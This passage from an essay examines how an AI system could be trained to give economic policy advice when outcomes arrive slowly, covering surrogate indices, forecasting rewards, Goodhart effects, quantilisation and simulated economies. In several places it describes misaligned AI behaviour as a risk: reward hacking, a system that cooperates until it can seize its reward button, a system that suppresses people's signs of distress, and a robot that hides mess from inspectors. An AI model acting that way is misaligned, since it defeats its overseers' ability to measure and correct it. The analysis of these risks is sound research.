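Silver and Sutton discuss the thought experiment about a machine that turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips. They argue that, with their design, people would show signs of concern long before that point, and the reward network would change its weights in response. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents acting alone over long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. Silver made the same case on a podcast but said he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that signs of distress are measurements too, and that a system could suppress them without removing their cause.

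Even with a well-behaved system, this kind of correction would work better for some harms than for others. If a tax reform puts people out of work, they complain within months and the ministry can reverse the reform. If the system lets teaching get slightly worse each year, people may not raise concerns for a decade.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay is more optimistic, suggesting that developers may be unable to build extremely capable systems until they have largely solved reward hacking. An AI that does research, if rewarded for papers that look good, would produce convincing papers whose ideas don't work, and progress would stall until someone found better rewards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess and Go, avoided the problem because it trained in games where cheating was impossible. If the commenter is right, methods for specifying what people want would have to improve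 along with the systems' abilities.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a person tells a system to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only when the money is in the bank, after a waiting period and careful checks. This would reward real success, so developers could train very profitable systems without making them trustworthy. The system would cooperate until it could seize the button. The commenter objects that human grading is slow and expensive and would cancel most of the benefit of automation. Byrnes thinks people can often judge a result easily, as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

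His answer is convincing for money in a bank account but not for the ministry's goal. Officials would have to wait ten years before pressing the button, and even then they could not be sure that the system had caused the growth. For output over a decade, the commenter's prediction seems more plausible, because poor rewards would keep the system from getting good at the task. This is only limited reassurance, because a system could learn to plan well by training on tasks with quick results, such as making money, and the ministry could then instruct it to raise output. Byrnes's concern about correction would apply to that system too.

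### Learning from programmes that have already ended

The ministry could avoid the wait by training a system on past results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Experience Feedback*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Atashbar (2024) tried this with the IMF's lending programmes. Countries that borrow from the IMF agree to conditions, such as a limit on government borrowing. The IMF's MONA database records whether countries met those conditions in programmes from 2002 onwards.

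Atashbar first trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to predict whether a country would meet a condition. Its inputs were the country, the type of IMF arrangement, the policy area and a description of the condition. He counted partly met conditions as met, and waived or delayed ones as not met. On the 20% of the data he held back from training, the classifier scored more than 82% on accuracy and three related measures.

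He then used the classifier as a reward model for LLaMA 2-7B, a language model from Meta. The model wrote proposals in response to prompts asking for a suitable policy for a given country. For each proposal, the classifier estimated the probability that the country would meet such a condition. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted the model to write proposals that received higher estimates. Nobody had to carry out a policy or wait for its effects during training.

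Atashbar reports that the trained model's proposals were closer to policies that had succeeded in the past, and gives three pairs of answers from before and after training as examples. When asked about financial reform, the model recommended better banking regulation and more transparency before training. After training, it recommended stronger oversight, a more resilient banking sector and an Extended Fund Facility, which is a type of IMF loan. All three later answers name a type of IMF arrangement. The classifier had learned from records that included the arrangement type, so the model may simply have learned that mentioning one raised its score.

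The 82% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often countries meet their conditions. If they met 80%, a classifier that always predicted success would be right 80% of the time. And if records from the same country and programme appeared in both the training and test data, the test would have been easier than predicting the results of a new programme.

Even with a perfect classifier, a more serious problem would remain, because a country can meet a condition without benefiting from it. A government can easily publish a report on its state-owned companies, but may find it very hard to halve its deficit. The reward therefore favours proposals that are easy to carry out, regardless of their effect on output. Rewarding growth in the years after each programme would be closer to the ministry's goal, but it would give far fewer independent results, and these would be confounded because countries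 tend to turn to the IMF in a crisis.

Training against an imperfect classifier can make its errors worse. Imagine 1,000 proposals, of which countries would carry out half successfully, and a classifier that judges 82% of each half correctly. It approves 410 of the good proposals and 90 of the bad ones, so 18% of those it approves would fail. But reinforcement learning changes the mix of proposals by making high-scoring ones more common. If the model discovers a kind of bad proposal that the classifier reliably approves, the failure rate can rise far above 18%.

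Atashbar warns that the method may favour policies that suited past conditions over new ones, and that it cannot replace the statistical research needed to separate causes from coincidences. He recommends using it to supplement the work of IMF staff. That limited role seems right, because his results show that a developer can turn a policy archive into a reward, but they do not show that the resulting advice would improve an economy.

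### Rewarding forecasts

Another way to use past events is to reward a system for predicting them. Suppose the question is whether unemployment will exceed 5% next December, and the system answers with a probability *p*. Once the official figure comes out, a training procedure can calculate the Brier score:

penalty = (p − o)²

Here *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if unemployment exceeds 5%, and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, that forecast's average penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 90%. The system therefore does best by giving accurate probabilities rather than overstating its certainty.

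There are many more events to predict than policies to try. A developer can ask a model to forecast next month's prices, exports and job vacancies in every country that publishes them. Using past events also avoids the wait for results, provided those results are not in the model's training text. This is easy to arrange for one-month forecasts, because if the training text ends in June, the developer can use events from July onwards. For ten-year forecasts with results from 2026, the developer would need a model whose training text ends by 2016.

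A system that forecasts accurately can still give bad policy advice. In the earlier example, the government spent extra money in every slump, and growth was lower in those years even though the spending helped. A forecaster given only whether the government is spending extra should predict lower growth when it is, and will receive a low penalty for doing so. If the ministry used these forecasts to choose a policy, it would never spend extra. Telling the system about the slump doesn't solve the problem, because the record contains no slumps without the spending. The ministry could ask for a forecast under each policy, but only the forecast for the policy it adopted would ever receive a score.

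A system that chooses its own actions can vary them and learn from how the results differ. This is an advantage of Silver and Sutton's approach over learning from an archive. The ministry could allow this for decisions small enough to test in randomised trials, but not for the national budget.

### Which outcomes can serve as rewards

How much a system can learn from outcomes depends on the delay and the number of cases. The table below compares four goals over ten years, using invented but realistic numbers. The last column gives the smallest effect the system could reliably detect, by the same statistical standards as before, if it used all the results to compare two options.

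| Goal | Time until a result | Results in ten years | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of web visitors who buy (5%, with 10,000 visitors a day) | 1 day | 36.5 million | 0.02 percentage points |
| Sales growth in 200,000 firms | 1 year | 2 million | 0.2 points |
| Output growth in 400 districts | 2 years | 2,000 | 0.4 points |
| One country's output over a decade | 10 years | 1 | none |

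The figures for firms and districts assume the standard deviations used earlier, 50 points for firms and 3 for districts. They are somewhat optimistic, because they treat repeated results from the same firm or district as independent. A real system would also have to divide its results among many decisions. Web pages would provide enough results for thousands of decisions, while districts would provide enough for only a few, and only if those decisions had large effects.

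A long delay matters less when many cases run at the same time. If a ministry randomly assigned 100,000 pupils to two ways of teaching mathematics and recorded their earnings ten years later, it would then have 100,000 results. The system would learn something about a slow outcome, though late and perhaps about a job market that had since changed.

Outcome rewards also require a measurement that the system can influence only by doing what people want. Bank payments come close to this, but user satisfaction does not. A tax office, for example, could train a system to write reminder letters, because it sends hundreds of thousands of them and the payments arrive within weeks in an account the system can't access. Somebody would still have to check that the letters didn't raise more money by frightening people into paying tax they didn't owe.

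## Can early indicators stand in for a slow outcome?

Investment, employment and exam results respond to a policy long before ten-year output does. If the ministry knew how strongly each predicts later output, it could judge a reform after a year or two. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this and the conditions under which it gives the right answer.

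### How the index works

Medical researchers have long used early measurements, called surrogates, in place of slow outcomes. For example, they may judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Athey and colleagues combine several surrogates into one prediction, using two datasets. The experimental data record the surrogates and who received a treatment, but not the long-term outcome. The observational data, from another place or an earlier time, record the surrogates and the long-term outcome, but not who received the treatment.

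Write W for the treatment (1 or 0), S for the surrogates, X for characteristics measured beforehand and Y for the long-term outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome among cases in the observational data with the same surrogates and characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, observational data]

The treatment's effect on this prediction, measured in the experimental data, then serves as the estimate of its effect on Y. If the relationship is linear, the calculation is a weighted sum:

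effect on Y = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

Each γ comes from a regression of the outcome on the surrogates in the observational data. Suppose the ministry tries a reform in randomly chosen districts. In older records, 1% more investment in the first two years goes with 0.3% more output in the tenth year, and one more percentage point of employment goes with 0.5% more output. If the reform raises investment by 2% and employment by 0.4 percentage points, the predicted effect on output is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8%.

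The method rests on three assumptions. In the notation below, A ⊥ B | C means that A carries no further information about B for someone who already knows C.

- *Unconfoundedness*: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experimental data. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes that a case would have with and without the treatment, and likewise for S. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experimental data. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogates, and no hidden cause may influence both the surrogates and the outcome.
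- *Comparability*: P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P records which of the two data sets a case belongs to. The same surrogates must lead to the same outcomes, on average, in both.

The observational data must also include cases that resemble those in the experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that under these conditions the effect on the index equals the average effect on the outcome. They also prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets alone, since neither contains both W and Y. The ministry would have to assume surrogacy and comparability until the ten years were over.

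### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 participants with 1,040 people who could not use the programme's services. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249.

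The researchers then set the long-term Riverside results aside and tried to estimate them from early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They learned the link between early records and long-term outcomes from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table gives estimates of the effect on employment in percentage points. The true figure is 6.4.

| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Early effect, assumed to last |
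|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index comes close to the nine-year result. Assuming the early effect would last gives nearly twice the true figure, because the effect faded. For earnings, the six-quarter index gives $239. The standard error for employment is 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data, because a prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later careers.

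The test was somewhat easier than the ministry's problem. The outcome was an average over 36 quarters, so the first six quarters made up a sixth of it. The researchers also knew the right answer when they judged six quarters to be enough. Stopping after one quarter would have given a badly wrong estimate of the effect, 1.1 points, with a misleadingly small standard error of 0.3.

Because they had the long-term results, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no clear sign that the programme affected employment by any other route. Comparability failed, because Riverside residents had slightly lower long-term employment than people elsewhere with the same early records. This caused little error in the estimate, but the estimate still depended heavily on both assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data would show only that the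 effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range would be −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so the data alone could not show whether the programme had raised or lowered employment.

### Policies that bypass the indicators

Consider again the tax holiday for companies that the ministry pays for by cutting school budgets. Suppose it raises investment by 3% and leaves employment unchanged. The index above then predicts a gain of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9% in tenth-year output. But the index contains nothing about schools, and worse schooling lowers tenth-year output by 1.9%:

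true effect = effect through the indicators + effect that bypasses them = 0.9 − 1.9 = −1%

A larger trial would measure the 0.9% more precisely but would not bring it closer to −1%. Adding exam results to the index would help, and Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason. But the ministry can add indicators only for the side effects it has thought of.

A policy can also move an indicator without causing the change that usually comes with it. In an example from Athey and colleagues, people who click on an informative advertisement often go on to buy the product. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index based on clicks would overrate it. Similarly, if the ministry offers a subsidy for one year, firms may use it to buy machines they would have bought later anyway. Investment rises at first, but by the tenth year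 the firms have no more machines than they would have had without the subsidy.

Surrogacy can fail even when a policy affects the outcome only through the indicators, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, districts with good managers may invest more and also grow faster for other reasons. The weight of 0.3 would then overstate the effect of extra investment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases with hidden causes like this.

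### What online companies have found

Online companies have far more experience with this problem than finance ministries do, because the largest run tens of thousands of randomised tests a year and most tests end within weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Participants largely agreed that early and late effects usually have the same sign. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

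They also found that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on as a surrogate. In the job-training data, the estimate from this simple measure had the right sign but was nearly twice as large as it should have been. It would have been good enough to decide whether the programme helped, but not to compare its benefits with its costs.

Sometimes, though, an early indicator moves in the opposite direction from the slow outcome. Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feed ranking of a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A system rewarded for activity in the first month would have learned to promote clickbait.

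One participant described how an early indicator can become less reliable when a team starts to aim at it. Suppose past tests show that people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60. A team could raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it might then no longer predict the 60-day figure.

Companies can estimate an index from ordinary records or from past experiments. Records are plentiful but confounded, and in a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from them were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Experiments are more reliable, but Sigerson and colleagues note that an index needs at least as many long-run experiments as it has components. With five indicators, the ministry would need at least five completed ten-year trials of similar policies. The participants concluded that nothing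 replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and they admitted that there is little systematic public evidence about how effects change over time.

A good surrogate index can still be a better training signal than raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target, and judged them by revenue over 18 months. A rule that maximised a surrogate index detectably outperformed the existing practice, but a rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not.

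### Predicting one year at a time

Value functions in reinforcement learning are similar to a surrogate index, since they predict future reward from the present situation. Temporal difference learning adjusts each estimate towards the one that follows, which allows a system to build a long-term prediction from short-term ones.

Growth over ten years is roughly the sum of ten annual growth rates. Let Vₖ(s) be the growth that a country in situation s can expect over the next k years. Then

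Vₖ(s) = E[g + Vₖ₋₁(s′)]

where g is growth in the coming year and s′ is the country's situation at the end of it. V₀ is zero. The system can learn V₁ from one-year results, use V₁ and more one-year results to learn V₂, and continue up to V₁₀. After each observed year, training moves Vₖ(s) a little way towards g + Vₖ₋₁(s′), so no step requires a completed decade. The system could therefore learn from the Penn World Table's 13,505 annual growth rates instead of its 1,295 country-decades.

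In return, the method needs a stronger assumption. The description of the present must include everything about the past that matters for the future. Mathematicians call this the Markov property, and it amounts to assuming surrogacy at every step. The assumption holds in backgammon because the board shows everything that matters. An economy is harder to describe. If the ministry's description includes investment and employment but not the quality of schools, the method predicts the same growth for a country that has just cut its school budget as for an otherwise identical one that hasn't. The estimates also assume that future governments will behave like those in the data.

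Small errors can grow as the predictions build on one another. Suppose the effect of a reform fades by 20% a year, but the system has learned a rate of 10%. After one year, it predicts that 90% of the effect will remain, but 80% does. After ten years, it predicts 35% (0.9¹⁰), but only 11% (0.8¹⁰) remains.

### Seeing the true reward only sometimes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a related approach called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its true reward in only a small fraction of its attempts but is judged on all of them. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot whose true reward comes from a long, careful inspection. The robot might learn to predict the inspector's verdict from people's answers to "is the room clean?", and later from visible dirt, which is even easier to check. It also has to learn when each proxy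 is reliable.

A simple system would ignore the episodes without inspections and learn very slowly. Amodei and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. The system can also learn from uninspected episodes how one situation leads to another, which improves its value estimates. The inspections may be random, or the system may ask to see the reward where it would learn most from it.

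Unlike the observational data behind a surrogate index, the inspections cover the system's own behaviour. If inspectors choose episodes at random, comparability holds by design, at least for the system's current behaviour. A robot that hid mess under the rug would please the user but fail the inspection, so it would learn that a pleased user no longer meant a clean room. Amodei and colleagues think this gives the system a reason to be open with people, because it needs their honest reactions to predict its true reward.

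Inspections are less likely to catch rare tricks. If the ministry's system ran programmes in 400 districts and evaluators studied 20 of them at random, a trick used in 40 districts would appear in about two of the evaluations. A trick used in only one district would have a 95% chance of being missed. For national output over ten years, the ministry would have no inspected episodes until the decade ended.

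### Advice and long-term well-being

Long-term well-being is another slow outcome, but it has many more cases. People increasingly ask chatbots about relationships and difficult decisions, while developers train chatbots largely on which reply people prefer at the time. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Its example is someone who repeatedly asks whether an ambiguous romantic interest is serious. A comforting answer may do no harm once, but the same answer over several weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship.

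The signal they propose that takes the fewest resources is a score for features of each reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective. These scores are surrogates, so researchers would first have to check them against real outcomes. A value model, which predicts from part of a conversation how the whole will turn out, takes more resources. Comparing complete conversations by their later results, such as how much people regret what they did, takes the most.

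Developers can use a value model to give feedback after every reply without changing which behaviour earns the most reward in the end. With a technique called potential-based shaping, each reply earns an extra reward of

Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply)

where Φ is the predicted outcome. Over a conversation these extra rewards add up to the last Φ minus the first, because every value in between cancels. If developers fix the last Φ at the same number for every conversation, a reply that briefly inflates the prediction gains nothing overall. But this protection works only if the real outcome eventually arrives and enters the reward. As Anderson and colleagues point out, someone also still has to decide what a good outcome is.

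They suggest asking willing users to answer questionnaires days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate the chatbot and later, if the answers prove valid, to train it. They accept that such data are noisy and sensitive, but argue that developers already shape people's lives by training for engagement, without checking the results. The proposal remains untested, but it has better prospects than the ministry's because a company could randomly assign thousands of users to two versions and have results within months. However, users who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who have stopped using the chatbot.

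### What maximising does to a proxy

All of these methods produce a proxy with some error. The error matters more when a system searches for the highest-scoring plan than when the ministry compares two reforms, because the search favours plans whose errors are large and positive.

Write U for the proxy, V for the true value and X for the error, so that U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Among 1,000 plans, the highest score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score:

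E[V | U = u] = u/2

The winning plan therefore has a true value of about 2.3. If one unit is 1% of output, the ministry expects a gain of 4.6% and gets about 2.3%. That is disappointing, but much better than the average gain of 0 from picking a plan at random.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the index. The index's error for that plan is between 20 and 2,000, and the plan's true value is no better than average.

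| Number of plans | Proxy score of the best, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, one plan in 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Searching through more plans always helps when errors are normally distributed, but if some errors are huge, it helps only at first. The benefit then disappears because the search becomes almost certain to find a flawed plan.

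Huge errors occur in economic statistics. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because a few multinational companies moved intellectual property there. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, growth that high would be about ten standard deviations above zero and would practically never happen.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) must grow without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what such errors do to a search. If the error is independent of the value and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense), and the value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, then

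E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

So if a system accepts only plans with very high proxy scores, those plans are on average no better than plans it picks at random. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, the average value instead rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that value has no upper limit.

Optimising an early indicator can make the true outcome worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes cases where optimising a proxy stops helping from cases of "strong Goodhart", where further optimisation lowers the true value. The flawed plans in the table would lower the true value if they also cost money to carry out.

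Developers often try to contain errors in a reward model by penalising a chatbot for drifting away from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability that the original chatbot gives response x, and P(x) is the probability after training. Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting the divergence between P and Q doesn't prevent the problem. When rewards are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can reach any average reward with a divergence as small as one likes. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Training that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.013. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in a million also adds at least 1, with a divergence of only about 0.00003.

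Reward models do not seem to have such heavy tails so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available ones. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 pieces of chatbot-written text roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random text were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for text with exceptionally high scores but found only small gains. Both reward models are small and several years old, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

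Yet over-optimisation happens even with light tails. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who optimised chatbots increasingly strongly for high scores from a reward model. Beyond a certain point, the chatbots' true performance fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on value. In their example, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad plans, but has large, normally distributed errors for mediocre ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of value, the highest scores all come from mediocre plans with large positive errors.

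*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that when value and error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the problem. The paper's conditions presumably exclude cases like this one. The example is a realistic worry for the ministry, because its index would be least reliable for unfamiliar plans, and a system searching for high scores would try many of those.

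### Choosing at random from the best

One response is to search less hard for plans with high proxy scores. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation*, in which a system takes plans from a trusted source, ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted source might be the ministry's economists, whose proposals are sometimes bad but rarely disastrous.

The method comes with a guarantee. A plan that the economists would propose with probability p has at most probability p/q under quantilisation, so for any kind of harm that cannot be negative,

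expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

The guarantee holds whatever errors the proxy contains. Suppose, as before, that one in 1,000 of the economists' proposals is flawed, and that carrying it out would reduce output by 5%. Picking a proposal at random gives an expected loss of 0.005%. With q = 1%, the system picks from the top 10 proposals in every 1,000, and the expected loss is at most 100 times as large, or 0.5%. The loss reaches that limit here because flawed proposals always score highest and so make up one in ten of the top group.

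Leaving that cost aside, the system's choice would have an average value of about 1.7, compared with 0.8 for the plan with the highest score among 1,000. But the ministry has to choose q well. With q = 0.1%, flawed plans would fill the entire top group and the average value would be about zero. Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes this situation, since raising the score threshold ever higher is the same as making q ever smaller. The right q depends on how common flawed plans are, which the ministry may not know.

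Quantilisation also loses some of the benefit when the proxy is good. With normal errors and no flawed plans, q = 1% gives an average value of 1.9, while the best of 1,000 plans gives 2.3 and the best of a million gives 3.4. A system limited to its economists' proposals cannot discover strategies that experts overlook, and such discoveries are what Silver and Sutton most want from AI. For example, the system will never choose a land tax if no economist at the ministry would propose one.

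The guarantee weakens when the system makes many decisions. If it picks ten annual budgets separately, each with q = 1%, a particular combination can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as if the economists had drafted them all. The limit then offers no useful protection against harm that comes from the combination, such as ten years of small cuts to the same schools. The ministry could keep the factor at 100 by having the system choose once among complete ten-year plans, but the ministry would need a supply of such plans that it already trusted.

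## Can simulated economies supply the missing examples?

A simulated economy, unlike a real one, can go through the same decade many times under different taxes. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained a tax-setting system this way at Salesforce. Training covered 400 million steps of a small artificial economy, or about 400,000 complete runs with ten tax periods each. By comparison, the Penn World Table has real data for at most 1,295 country-decades.

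### Four workers and a tax planner

The economy is a game on a grid. Four agents, controlled by neural networks, walk around a map and collect wood and stone. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns it coins, or sell its materials to the others on an open market. The agents differ in skill, so the least skilled earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Working also has a cost. An agent's utility, a number for how well off it is, is

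u = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − l

Here c is the number of coins the agent owns, l is the labour it has done, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose value as it gets richer. At each step the agent's reward is the change in u. The two least skilled agents learned to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build. Nobody had programmed these roles, and Zheng and colleagues took them as a sign that the game behaves like an economy.

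Another network, the planner, sets the taxes. Every 100 steps it chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the period all four agents get an equal share of the revenue. The planner can see the map, the market and everyone's coins, but not their skills. Its objective is

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents own the same amount and 0 if one agent owns everything.

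Training runs two loops at the same time. In the inner loop, the agents learn how best to work and trade under the current taxes. In the outer loop, the planner learns which taxes produce the most welfare once the agents have responded. Running both together makes learning unstable, because a change in taxes alters how the agents do best to behave, which in turn alters which taxes work. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first. They then introduced taxes under a cap that rose gradually from 10% to 100%, and rewarded the planner for varying its choices so that it kept exploring.

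They compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, the US federal rates of 2018, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The Saez formula gives the best tax rate on an extra coin for someone with income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e)

G is the weight that the government puts on people earning more than z, and α compares the number of people earning about z with the number earning more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra coin. With G = 0.4, α = 1.5 and e = 0.5, the best tax rate is 44%. If people respond half as strongly, the best rate is 62%.

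| Tax system | Coins produced | Equality | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 3,285 | 39% | 1,278 |
| US federal rates, 2018 | 2,656 | 48% | 1,261 |
| Saez formula | 2,759 | 52% | 1,435 |
| AI Economist | 2,907 | 57% | 1,664 |

The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity over ten periods. This measure somewhat favoured the planner, because the formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities in a single period.

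The ministry would care most about the number of coins, which was highest without taxes. In this game, taxes pay for transfers between agents but not for roads or schools. A planner trained here to maximise output would be rewarded for abolishing taxes, but only because the designers left out public services.

### The test with human players

Zheng and colleagues then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the game in groups of four. Each player earned $5 plus a bonus that depended on their utility. The researchers removed trading because they could not find an interface that people could use. They also made building the only action that required labour, and cut the income thresholds to a third because people produced less than the AI agents. They used one schedule for the planner's taxes, which had done well in simulation.

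Players completed 125 five-minute games, and the researchers excluded 14 with very low output. The planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, so the 16% lead did not reappear. The planner's taxes scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players' utility (42, against 24 to 37).

People also behaved differently from the AI agents, for instance by blocking one another's access to wood and stone. It is encouraging, then, that the taxes worked for them at all. But they were playing almost the same game as the agents, so the test could not show how the taxes would work in a real country. Zheng and colleagues said they did not endorse the tax schedule for real use.

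### Larger and more realistic simulations

Later work showed that the AI Economist's planner was more complicated than its task required. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the planner observed with a fixed list of ones, and the planner performed just as well. It had apparently found a good fixed set of tax rates and gained nothing from adjusting them to the state of the economy. In two of three other simulations, a much simpler algorithm matched or beat the planner by mostly repeating the best policy so far and occasionally trying another.

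Gasztowtt and colleagues used language models as planners instead. They gave each model a description of the situation and a list of earlier policies with their results, then asked it for the next policy. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash found good policies in far fewer attempts than five other methods. The simulations were small games about cooperation, including one in which agents tend to overharvest a shared resource. The researchers judged the policies by payoffs in those same games.

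Other researchers have made the economy itself more realistic. *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025) uses TaxAI as a test environment, where a government sets taxes on wages and wealth for many households and decides how much of output to spend. The paper also uses a language model to interpret economic news for each household.

*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general simulator, with households, firms, banks and several kinds of government agency that users can combine for more than 25 tasks. In one task, a pension authority tries to keep its fund solvent as the population ages. A planner trained by reinforcement learning kept the fund going for 165 simulated years, nearly 100 years longer than a policy based on real data with retirement at 67. But when reinforcement learning controlled all three of the tax, pension and central bank authorities, the simulation lasted only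 5 years. With language models in all three roles, it lasted 7 years. It lasted 79 years when the Saez formula set taxes and reinforcement learning controlled the other two authorities.

Mi, Yang and colleagues checked the realism of their simulated households against a 2022 survey of American household finances, and the match improved with more simulated households. But the households had learned their behaviour from the same survey, so the comparison shows that they imitated it well but doesn't test whether they would respond correctly to a new pension rule.

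*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate 100 workers. Each worker had a skill level drawn from American census data and a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who dislikes high taxes. The same model also acted as the planner, setting tax rates to maximise a weighted sum of the workers' utilities. The skills closely reproduced the American income distribution, but that does not test how people would change their hours after a tax reform. In their abstract, Karten and colleagues describe the planner's result as an improvement on the Saez formula, but in their introduction they describe it only as similar.

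*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation closest to the ministry's problem. Its simulated households learned from American surveys for 2014 to 2018 how much to spend and work. Economic equations, which the researchers fitted to national statistics for 2015 to 2019, turn these decisions into national output. Simulated and observed household spending in 2020 to 2024 overlapped by 94.9%, and a one-year forecast for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output. Output usually changes by only a few per cent a year, so the forecast is less impressive than it sounds. A simulation that started in 2014 and ran without new data missed the 2020 fall in output, which no economic model could reasonably have predicted from earlier data.

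In the planning test, a language model from DeepSeek proposed tax policies, tried them in the simulator and chose among them based on their simulated effects. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.89% higher than when the same model chose taxes without the simulator. With a simulated epidemic in 2020, the gain was 10.29%. But the researchers measured these gains in the same simulator that the model had used to choose its policies.

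### Exploiting errors in the simulator

If a planner searches for policies that raise output in a simulator, it will favour policies whose benefits the simulator overestimates, just as a search for high scores on a surrogate index favours plans with large errors. This can happen without the planner detecting the simulator's errors.

Zheng and colleagues saw agents in the AI Economist exploit the tax rules in a similar way, by alternating between high and low incomes to pay less tax. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins in each period and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two periods pays 55 + 55 = 110. If it earns 50 in one period and 250 in the next, it pays only 25 + 65 = 90. The simulation was useful here because it revealed a loophole that real taxpayers might also find. By contrast, a planner that exploits a mistake in the simulator finds something that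 would not work in reality.

The 8.89% gain in *Economic World Model* could include such mistakes. Output in the simulator follows

Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α)

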